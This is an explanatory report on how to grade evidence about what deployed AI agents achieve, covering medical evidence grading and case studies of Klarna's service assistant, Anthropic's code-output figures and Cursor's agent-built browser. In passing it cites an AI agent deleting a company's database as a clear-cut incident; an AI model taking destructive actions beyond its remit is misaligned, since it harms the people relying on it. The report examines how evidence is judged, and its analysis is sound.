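# Grading the evidence about what deployed AI agents accomplish

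## What claims about AI agents assert, and how evidence is graded

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with limited human direction. Given a faulty program, an agent opens the files, makes a change, runs the tests and tries something else if they fail, whereas a chatbot only suggests a fix. Most of the well-known agents came out in 2024 or later. Accounts of what they accomplish come from the firms that sell them, the workers who use them, researchers who run experiments, and journalists who hear about failures. These accounts conflict. Some of the conflict is about facts, but much of it arises because people use one word, usually "productivity", for several quantities.

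### The terms

Researchers do not agree on what separates an agent from other software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the definition open and instead sets entry requirements for the 30 products it catalogues. A product had to do most of its work without continuous user input and pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It also had to change things in its surroundings, not just converse, and handle loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. Some of the most quoted productivity figures come from tools that would not meet these requirements. For example, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of GitHub Copilot that suggested code while a programmer worked. Results for such tools are at best indirect evidence about agents.

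The Index admitted only products that the public could use with little setup. That criterion is too narrow here because many of the disputed claims concern agents used inside the companies that built them. From here on, an agent counts as deployed once people rely on it for real work, whether or not anyone outside the company can buy it.

Productivity is the value of what people produce for a given amount of work. Uplift is the ratio of what people produce with AI to what the same people would have produced without it, so an uplift of 1.2 means they produce 20% more. Uplift can differ from the gain in speed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased both their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while for value it was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.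 One likely reason for the gap is task substitution, which happens when people choose different tasks because AI makes some of them quicker. A researcher who has an agent build an interactive dashboard may save days over building it by hand, but might never have built it without the agent, and the project may hardly need it.

Reliability is how often an agent succeeds when someone repeats the same or similar work under real conditions. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. Suppose each succeeds in half of all attempts, but the first completes the same half of the tasks every time, while the second passes or fails every task as if by coin toss. A manager can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference.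 It takes each task's success rate p over several runs, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the results across tasks. Over many runs, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0. The paper's full definition of reliability also covers whether the agent still performs well when an instruction is reworded or a tool fails, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do.

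### Four questions inside one claim

Suppose a company gives its programmers AI tools in January, and by June they are shipping pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) faster. *How to Be Wrong*, a lesson on measurement errors in studies of AI coding tools, uses this case to show what a before-and-after comparison leaves out. If the company claims that the tools helped, that claim raises four separate questions: whether the speedup happened, whether the tools caused it, whether the result was worth having, and whether it will hold for other people, tasks and models.

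The company's own records can answer the first, if they are accurate and someone outside can see them. They cannot answer the second. Between January and June the company in the example also hired three developers, rebuilt its automated testing and delivery system and switched cloud provider. To credit the agent one needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it: here, how fast the same team would have shipped in June with no AI tools. Nobody ever observes this. As Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, put it formally, each person has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, and the effect on that person is the difference between the two, but only one of them ever occurs. What researchers can do is compare groups:

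observed difference between groups = average effect of the agent + difference due to everything else

If researchers assign the agent at random, the last term averages zero over many hypothetical repetitions of the study. It is not zero in any single study, so researchers report a 95% interval, the range of effects compatible with the data after allowing for chance. For example, an estimate of 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, is compatible with either a large time saving or a small slowdown.

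The interval does not account for bias. Selection bias is error that arises when the people, tasks or results observed differ systematically from those not observed. In a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. A study has internal validity when its design rules out alternative explanations, such as selection bias, for its results on the people and tasks it includes. A comparison of programmers who volunteered to use an agent with those who declined lacks internal validity, because the volunteers may have been faster to begin with.

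A claim about value is a claim that the result was worth having. Companies usually rely on a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for value. Lines of code are the classic example. A programmer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones has improved the software, but the line count falls by 1,800. Pull requests have a similar weakness, because a programmer can split one piece of work into several pull requests.

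The last question is external validity, which Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, describes as relevance to a definable group in a particular setting. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a trial with 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI features cut the time on one complex task by about 21%. They warned against assuming that their figure, which was for Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024, would apply to other tools or later dates.

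### Converting speed figures

Most trials of speed measure the change in the time a task takes, while headlines usually give the change in the rate of work, and readers easily confuse the two. If S is the fractional change in time, the new rate is 1/(1 + S) times the old one. If a task takes 19% longer, the new rate is 1/1.19, or 0.84 times the old one, a 16% drop. If it takes 18% less time, the new rate is 1/0.82, or 1.22 times the old one. Each end of an interval converts the same way, but the two ends swap places because the longest time corresponds to the slowest rate.

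The 19% figure comes from a randomized trial by METR researchers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They use "speedup" for changes in time, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it properly refers to rates. The distinction matters more for larger effects. The Copilot experiment became famous for the result "55% faster", which ordinarily means 1.55 times the old rate. Becker and colleagues list it as a 56% speedup, meaning 56% less time, which is 2.27 times the old rate.

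| Study | Change in time | Interval | Rate compared with working without AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |
| Paradis and colleagues | about 21% shorter | large | 1.27 | large |
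| Peng and colleagues | 56% shorter | not shown | 2.27 | not shown |

These rates apply to the tasks in the study, not to a whole job. If tasks of that kind fill a quarter of someone's week, doing them in 18% less time shortens the week's work by 4.5%, and the overall rate rises to about 1.05. This figure still measures speed, and it equals uplift only if the person would have done the same tasks to the same standard without AI.

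### How medicine grades evidence

Medicine has long had to sort conflicting claims of this kind, and its most widely used method is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organizations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Reviewers rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so the same trials of an agent could provide fairly reliable evidence about time and poor evidence about the quality of the finished work.

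Study design sets the starting level. Randomized trials start high, while observational studies start low because something other than chance determined who got the treatment, so the groups may differ in ways that statistical adjustment does not remove. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the level, generally by one for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran a study, such as participants dropping out or knowing which treatment they received. Trials of agents always carry some of this risk, because programmers can tell whether they have an agent. Inconsistency means that studies give widely different answers and nobody can explain why. Tasks took 19% longer in one trial and 21% less time in another, but differences in the tools and the programmers may explain this. Indirectness means that the people, treatment, comparison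 or outcome in the studies differ from those one cares about. For example, Peng and colleagues had programmers write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, which is quite different from maintaining a million lines of old code. Imprecision means that the intervals are wide, and Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, have reviewers judge it against the smallest effect that would matter.

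Publication bias, the fifth reason, arises when unwelcome results go unpublished. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance on this part of the system, cites a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. The guidance treats a set of small studies, all industry-funded, as grounds for suspecting publication bias even when nobody has found a missing study. Much of the published evidence on AI tools comes from the companies that make them, and companies rarely have to register a study before running it.

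Evidence can also be upgraded when the effect is very large, because confounding is unlikely to explain a doubling of risk and very unlikely to explain a fivefold increase. Those thresholds apply to medical risks, so only the reasoning carries over to agents. Differences in who chose to use the tool could easily explain a claimed 1.2-fold uplift from usage data, but a tenfold uplift, with a sound measure of output, would be harder to dismiss. Another reason to upgrade is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect, though this can mislead. Several studies once linked heavier coffee drinking to more pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. Similarly, METR found that people who use AI more report larger gains, but enthusiasm could produce both. The older Cochrane guidance also allows an upgrade when the likely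 biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

Collections of individual cases are almost always graded as very low certainty because they contain no comparison. GRADE makes an exception for harms that only the treatment can cause. One study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. It needed no control group because bowels almost never perforate on their own within a given month. The cause is similarly clear when an agent deletes a company's database, but the number of times agents were used is unknown, whereas the number of colonoscopies was known.

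### Cartwright's objection

In *Are RCTs the gold standard?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls randomized controlled trials (RCTs) "clinchers" because their conclusions follow by deduction if their assumptions hold. But she argues that the conclusion is narrow, since it establishes only that the treatment caused the outcome in at least some of the participants. Suppose an agent raises the output of newcomers to a project by 20% and lowers that of its veterans by 20%. A trial in which three-quarters of the participants are newcomers finds a 10% gain, while one in which three-quarters are veterans finds a 10% loss. Both results are correct, but a manager can't use either to predict the agent's effect on a team without knowing its mix of newcomers and veterans.

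A trial supports the claim that "it works somewhere", but a decision needs evidence that "it will work for us" (Cartwright, 2011, *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*). Getting from the first claim to the second requires understanding why the treatment works and knowing that the new setting has the conditions it depends on. Deaton and Cartwright call these conditions support factors and illustrate them with payments to families whose children attend school. In 29 estimates from a range of countries, the effect on attendance ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, and such payments cannot work where there is no school. For coding agents, plausible support factors are good automated tests and colleagues with time to review the code.

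GRADE offers a partial answer in its indirectness category, where reviewers judge whether the people and treatments in a study resemble the ones in question. Cartwright replies that people run trials because they do not know all the factors that matter, so they are poorly equipped to judge resemblance. This objection is especially strong for agents, because the treatment itself changes every few months.

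The difficulty of transferring trial results to new settings lends only limited support to other kinds of evidence. A vendor's before-and-after figure faces the same difficulty, and it doesn't securely establish what caused the change in the first place. Cartwright argues that a less rigorous method may still serve a decision better if it brings real knowledge of the new setting, which is a reason to combine methods. Deaton and Cartwright also concede that trials need few assumptions, which helps persuade a distrustful audience, such as the one companies face when they make claims about their own products. It therefore makes sense to keep GRADE's starting order for the question of cause, and to treat transfer to other settings as a question that no study design settles.

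### A provisional ranking

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how much weight each deserves, before anyone looks at a study's details, in judging whether agents caused a gain in real work. The top two places follow from how those methods compare work with and without the tool. A randomized field trial assigns a tool by chance to people or tasks in their normal work. A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes who has the tool for reasons unrelated to how well they work. The order below these two is a judgement. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, rank above usage records because anyone with access can rerun them, although METR notes a common concern that they overstate what agents do in practice. Surveys rank lower because respondents find it hard to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

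Evidence that ranks low here can still be strong evidence on another question. A working program that anyone can run is strong evidence that the program exists and is useful, even if nobody knows how many failed attempts came before it. The ranking is a hypothesis, to be tested against claims that people later reversed or disputed.

| Provisional rank | Kind of evidence | Question it answers best | Typical error |
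|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomized field trials | Did the agent cause it? | The people, tasks or tools differ from those that matter now |
| 2 | Natural experiments | Did the agent cause it? | Something else changed at the same time, or the outcome is a proxy |
| 3 | Benchmarks and simulated work | Can the agent do this task, and how consistently? | Test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| 4 | Usage records | Did it happen, and how widely? | Selection bias in who uses agents and for what |
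| 5 | Demonstrations and outputs that outsiders can inspect | Did it happen, and was the result worth having? | Only the best attempts appear |
| 6 | Surveys and workers' own estimates | What do users think they gained, and where? | Respondents overestimate, often by mistaking speed for value |
| 7 | Incident reports | Did this failure happen? | Nobody knows how many uses went well |
| 8 | Company announcements and internal figures | What does the company count, and how much of it is there? | The seller chose the measure and the moment |

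## Company announcements and internal figures

A company that uses an agent has better records of the agent's work than any outsider, but usually publishes only a few numbers from them. The company chooses what to count, over which period, and when to release the result. Its announcement rarely includes a baseline, so readers cannot tell what the number would have been without the agent. Even an accurate figure can mislead, for example if the company tracks twenty measures and announces the one that improved most.

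For these reasons, announcements are at the bottom of the provisional ranking. Readers can still often learn more from an announcement by finding out how the company calculated the number and comparing it with accounts published for other purposes. Klarna and Anthropic have both disclosed enough for readers to do this.

### How Klarna counted 700 agents

On 27 February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company known for "buy now, pay later" loans, announced first-month results for a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to the release, which FF News ran as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and resolved their errands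 in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. The company had reason to want good news that week, since Fortune (2024) reported that it was emerging from steep losses and considering a stock market listing.

The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained the figure of 700 in an interview for CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024). Klarna employs no customer service workers and buys the service from outside suppliers. It had needed about 3,000 of their workers on average and now needed 700 fewer. The assistant therefore replaced just under a quarter of the labour, although it took two-thirds of the chats. This is most likely because it took the simplest questions, though the suppliers' staff may also have had work other than chats.

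A different method would have given a very different total. At the old 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats come to about 420,000 hours, a month's work for about 2,600 people. That figure would overstate the saving, because 11 minutes was the customer's time and a worker can handle several chats at once. But a less careful company could have announced it from the same records, and readers would have had no way to challenge it.

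Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's service workers already had an AI "co-pilot" before the launch, so the 700 figure measures what the assistant added to that tool, not the difference between using AI and using none.

Klarna's estimate of a $40 million saving has a weaker basis. Siemiatkowski described it as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer service in 2024 and what it now expected to spend. Both numbers were the company's own forecasts, and a more generous budget would have produced a larger estimate.

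Klarna's later filing for its stock market listing allows a rough check. Using the filing, Alex Johnson of Fintech Takes (2025) reported that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The 2024 drop of $37 million (15%) was close to the forecast saving of $40 million, and the assistant was running for most of that year, but costs had already fallen by $47 million (16%) in 2023 without it. The assistant may still have saved $40 million, since costs might have levelled off in 2024 without it, but the drop is poor evidence that it did.

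### What Klarna reversed

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that he said the company had given cost too much weight in organizing its service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna had only two new freelance workers and was piloting a scheme in which people would choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from these freelancers, the company was still not replacing employees who left.

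Later that month Klarna gave a more favorable account in its quarterly results. CX Dive (2025), a trade publication on customer service, reported that the company claimed steady satisfaction and "consistently high quality". Klarna also claimed a 40% fall in service cost per transaction, from $0.32 to $0.19. That comparison starts in early 2023, a year before the assistant launched.

Klarna's service could have got worse while its satisfaction scores held steady. If the assistant answers the easy questions and people answer the hard ones, their scores are not comparable. Easy questions should earn higher scores, so a score "on par" with humans might mean that the assistant handles them less well than people would. An average is also weak evidence about customers who needed a person and struggled to reach one. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024, he found that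 it recited documentation accurately and quickly passed him on to a human, so it worked "basically as a filter".

On its third-quarter earnings call in November 2025, Klarna (2025) raised its estimate of the assistant's work to about 853 full-time jobs. It said the assistant was saving $60 million but gave no period or baseline for that figure. If this saving and the earlier one are both annual, the saving per replaced job rose from about $57,000 to about $70,000, and the company did not explain why.

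Customer growth alone could explain the 22% increase from the work of 700 people to that of 853, without any improvement in the assistant. Over roughly the same time, Klarna's active customers grew by about 36%, from 84 million in early 2024 (EMARKETER, 2025) to the 114 million that Klarna reported in November 2025. More customers ask more questions, so an assistant that handles a constant share of them will do the work of more people as the customer base grows.

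Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose even though the company claimed a saving of $60 million. A second report by CX Dive (2025) compared the claim with the accounts, which show that this spending was $50 million in the third quarter, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier, while revenue rose 26%. The saving is relative to what Klarna thinks it would have spent, and nobody outside the company can see how it made that estimate.

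| Part of the claim | February 2024 | Later statements | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume handled | Two-thirds of service chats | Two-thirds of inquiries (May 2025) | No |
| Equivalent labour | 700 full-time workers | About 853 (November 2025) | No |
| Quality | On par with humans | "Lower quality", then "consistently high quality" (both May 2025), then "on-par" (November 2025) | Yes, then reasserted |
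| Human service workers | About 700 fewer needed from suppliers | Small freelance recruitment, with a human always available | Yes |
| Klarna's own employees | No new hiring | Departing employees still not replaced | No |

The stability of the volume claim also calls for some caution. In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% since launch and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Both figures match the original release, which reported the same 25% drop and a fall in response times from 11 minutes to 2, or 82%. Either performance had hardly changed in fifteen months, or Klarna was repeating its first-month results.

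### Misreadings in both directions

Much of the coverage treated the suppliers' workers as Klarna's employees, an easy mistake because Klarna's own workforce was shrinking at the same time. Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023, before the assistant went live, yet Fortune wrote in February 2024 that the assistant's success appeared to have changed how the company hired. Payments Dive (2025) gives the year-end totals from Klarna's filing: 5,527 employees in 2022, 4,352 in 2023 and 3,422 in 2024. More than half of that decline came before the launch. Siemiatkowski credits AI in general for the smaller workforce, which is a separate and much vaguer claim.

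By December, Fortune (2024) had run a story that cited the figure of 700 under a headline about Klarna stopping all hiring and replacing workers with AI. A year later, Computer Weekly (2025) reported that AI had taken on the work of departing staff and gave the figure of 853 in the next sentence. A reader would naturally count the 853 among the roughly 2,500 jobs Klarna had shed, although they were never on its payroll.

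Coverage in May 2025 erred the other way, overstating Klarna's return to human staff. Ivanova's headline described Klarna as flipping "from AI-first to hiring people again", but in the article she quoted the company as "very much still AI-first" and counted two freelancers. EMARKETER wrote that Klarna would "re-hire" service workers, but Klarna had never employed them. CX Dive stated that Klarna had laid off service representatives, but Siemiatkowski had told CBS News that the launch led to no layoffs and that the roughly 800 people dismissed in 2022 included no service workers. His account does not cover what happened to the suppliers' staff. Klarna's workforce kept shrinking, and Klarna (2026) put the decline since 2022 at 49%.

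Klarna's preferred measure, revenue per employee, adds to the confusion. Klarna's *Q3 25 Earnings Press Release* (2025) credited AI with improving the company's efficiency and reported that revenue per employee had tripled since 2022. This measure leaves out the suppliers' workers, the one group that the assistant demonstrably replaced. It also gives little information about cost. On the earnings call, Siemiatkowski said that the number of employees had fallen by 47% while average compensation had risen from $126,000 to $232,000. If both changes cover the same period, total pay fell by only about 2%.

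### Anthropic's eightfold increase in code

On 4 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) covered Anthropic's new post *When AI builds itself*, in which the developer of the Claude models released internal data about its work. The post states that the typical engineer merged, or added to the company's shared codebase, 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged.

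Unlike Klarna, Anthropic published a quarterly series going back to 2021, in which output per person is flat for four years before beginning to climb in 2025. The baseline is a little unclear, because one passage gives it as 2021 to 2025 and another as 2024. Using 2024 alone or all four flat years makes little difference, but including 2025 would raise the baseline. The "typical engineer" is an average. Anthropic divided all the code by the number of people who had contributed any in the past twelve months, so a minority of very heavy users could account for much of the increase.

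Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code are only a proxy measure. It added that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. People who are paid or praised for a count soon learn to raise it, which takes almost no effort with an agent. Without that reward, staff have one less reason to write needless code, but this doesn't show that the extra code was useful.

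Another result in the same post shows how much a number can depend on the choice of cases. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. The best model won 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20%. Anthropic disclosed how it had chosen the moments, reported the second result in a footnote, and warned that the test was not a like-for-like comparison. Someone who saw only the 64% figure would reasonably conclude that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

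### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about uplift. He treats a researcher's output Y as a product of two ingredients, code (q_n) and everything else (q_o), such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. This is the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard tool in economics for combining inputs. Suppose that code output rises by a factor M while the other work stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old one cancels q_o and leaves the uplift:

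U = M^β

If researchers spent half their time coding, then β = 0.5, and with M = 8 the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. It would be as if every researcher did everything 2.83 times as fast.

The formula fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general function, in which a parameter σ sets how easily one can replace the other. The answer barely changes, as the table shows. If other work were a severe bottleneck (low σ), people would move their time out of coding, and they could have merged 8 times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. That speedup would free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code substituted easily for other work (high σ), people would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup would explain the eightfold rise.

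| σ | Coding speedup needed for M = 8 | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if M = 8 | Uplift if M = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.22 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 1.97 |

The last column applies Kwa's formulas to his correction for wordier code. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use it. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives an M of about 4.4, and the basic formula then gives an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa calls the 1.83 "sketchy", with good reason. Its 95% interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, and that range alone puts the uplift anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.6. The developers in the trial also used much older models.

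Kwa also considers a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code. For example, if each kind took half of all coding time before AI, an eightfold rise would mean a speedup of 22.6 times on low-stakes code and 2.8 times on high-stakes code. Across the mixes he finds plausible, the uplift in this version is 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 after the correction for length.

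He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025, and in his experience the newer models are not much wordier, so the later growth must come mainly from something else.

The share of time spent coding, β, matters more than σ. Kwa sets β at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and he says there is substantial uncertainty about it. With M = 8, the uplift is 1.87 if β is 0.3 and 4.29 if β is 0.7.

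Kwa also assumes that people divide their time to get the most research done. Without this assumption, a large volume of code is not evidence that the code was worth writing. He concedes that task substitution may have produced a lot of barely useful code, and that people may write more code simply because AI has made it fun. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with work other than coding, which could make the estimate too low. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the uncorrected uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Weighing all this, he puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5 and thinks it is probably above 2.

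### The disagreement within METR, and Anthropic's lower estimate

Kwa presents these conclusions as his own and notes that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, finds an uplift of 2 for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his view too much based on one metric. Rush suggests that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6, too low to support a doubling. Rush is also less sure which people the average covers.

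Neither Kwa nor Rush can settle the size of the uplift from public data. Kwa's best argument is that the increase is so large that it takes several large corrections together to bring the uplift well below 2. But Rush's corrections are modest, and the only measurement behind any of them comes from ten developers. The eightfold figure is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's staff produce far more code, but it does little to show whether their uplift is nearer 1.6 or 2.8.

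Anthropic's estimate of its overall progress sounds lower. In April 2026, in the documentation for its Mythos Preview model, the company said that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the pace of its AI progress in a sustained way. Anthropic has not published its method. Kwa thinks the two estimates probably measure different things, because AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers, and speeding up researchers does not add computing power. He uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research equals researcher uplift to the power 0.55 multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace of research by 1.77, and an uplift of 2.1 multiplies it by about 1.5. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

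The two statements are therefore compatible, and someone who quotes only one will give a misleading impression of the company. Anthropic could narrow the range without revealing any code. If it published the share of time its researchers now spend coding, outsiders could estimate σ. A comparison of how many lines humans and Claude need for the same function would replace the 1.83 figure with one for current models.

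## Demonstrations and outputs that outsiders can inspect

When a company publishes the program or proof that its agents produced, anyone with the right skills can run or read it without relying on the company's word. Critics can then expose a false description, sometimes within days. Outsiders cannot check Klarna's savings or Anthropic's line counts this way, because both companies keep the underlying records private.

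A company chooses which of its agent's outputs to publish. If one company runs an agent 100 times and publishes the best result, while another publishes its agent's first attempt, the two outputs may look the same. Neither output shows how often the agent succeeds, what the failed attempts cost or how much people helped.

### Two descriptions of one browser

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published on 14 January 2026 by the AI code editor company Cursor, describes an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked on one program at once. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran it, wrote that the agents first had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they waited for one another, and even after Lin's team changed how they claimed tasks, they avoided difficult work. The team then gave the agents separate roles. Planners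 created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.

To test this arrangement, the team gave it the goal of "building a web browser from scratch". The agents wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. In the post, Lin linked to the code and showed a video of the browser, but never stated that the browser worked.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was bolder on X, where he wrote that the browser "kind of works" in a post that drew over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. Truell also said that the browser had more than 3 million lines of code, a "from-scratch" engine for displaying pages and "a custom JS VM", the component that runs a page's JavaScript. According to the headline of Goldman's article, the agents built and ran a browser for a week "with no human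 help", but the agents ran for a week, not the browser.

### What outsiders found

Two days after the blog post, a pseudonymous programmer tried to build the browser, or turn its source code into a working application. The attempt stopped with 34 errors, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. None of the 100 most recent commits (saved changes to the code) built cleanly either, and Cursor had not marked any version as working. The programmer concluded that the browser had apparently never been buildable, but conceded that Cursor's blog had never explicitly claimed it was.

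A sample of 100 commits is too small to support that conclusion. Lin told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak and made thousands of commits an hour. At that rate, 100 commits cover six minutes at most. Even the average over the three-week research project, which produced nearly 30,000 commits, is about 60 an hour, so 100 commits cover less than two hours. Lin also said the system deliberately tolerated small errors, because requiring every commit to build would have held up all the other agents. That explains a broken commit, but Cursor could still have picked a working version before it published.

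Other programmers read the browser's list of outside libraries. On the forum Hacker News, nindalf found QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, and two components of Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and concluded that the project was just Servo "with extra steps". In the same discussion, Taffy's author confirmed that the browser used Taffy, another library, for two modern page layout methods, but said the older methods looked custom-written.

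A list of the libraries a program can call doesn't show how much of its work they do. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, agreed that the agents could have written some of the browser's libraries themselves and said he had begun removing those. But he denied that the agents had only combined existing libraries, and another commenter pointed out that Servo's components handled just a few jobs, such as reading HTML. In a separate reply, Lin said that the JavaScript engine was custom, though it was being developed in a copy of his earlier parser project. He told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents had to write, and that one agent had brought in QuickJS as a stopgap because other agents were still working on the browser's own engine.

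Lin soon released a newer version that fixed the build. On 19 January, Willison followed the new instructions and got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's homepage looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Willison took glitches like these as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine, and called the result "very impressive".

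Specialists were harsher about the code's quality. One self-described browser expert who replied to Lin agreed that the agents had not just connected libraries or copied another engine, but called the result a "uniquely bad design" that could never support a real engine. According to DigitalToday, Oliver Medhurst, an engineer with experience building browsers, said that Servo and another project, Ladybird, achieve more with under a million lines.

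| Claim | What outsiders could establish |
|---|---|
| Over 1 million lines (Lin) or over 3 million (Truell) | The code was very large; Willison later put it at about 1.6 million lines of Rust, the programming language |
| Built "from scratch" | Partly false, because outside libraries did some of the core work |
| "Custom JS VM" | The code existed, but JavaScript was still switched off on 23 January |
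| "Kind of works" | The public version did not build on 16 January, but displayed real pages by 19 January |
| A week without human intervention | The code cannot show this |

The claim in the last row rests on Lin's statement to Willison that nobody can steer the system during a run, only stop it. People did help beforehand by supplying the official web standards, teaching the agents to compare their pages with reference images, and experimenting extensively with the prompts. Commenters asked whether a person or an agent had repaired the build, but the public record did not settle the question. Cursor's agent appeared to have contributed to at least one fix, but the commits carried several user names.

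### The critic's own browser

The critic, embedding-shapes, then built a browser over three days by directing a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 20,000 lines of code. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) opened his own blog in the browser and found everything in the right place except for one missing image. The browser used no outside Rust libraries, but relied on the operating system to draw text and images.

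Cursor's browser had about 80 times as much code. The projects differed in scope, so the ratio isn't a fair measure of efficiency, but it is another reminder that line counts are a poor proxy. Willison had assumed that a browser would take millions of lines and an elaborate system of agents, but he changed his mind. He had earlier predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he now expected a small team to build one fit for everyday use by then.

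The dispute therefore discredited "from scratch" as a description of Cursor's code, but neither it nor the failed build showed that agents can't build a browser. An agent produced a smaller one within eleven days. That browser does not support Cursor's claim about autonomy, however, because a skilled programmer directed the agent throughout.

### What a proof checker settles

Programmers could argue for weeks about whether Cursor's browser "worked" because the word has no exact meaning. Mathematics can avoid this problem. A person or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated, no matter who wrote the proof or what they stood to gain.

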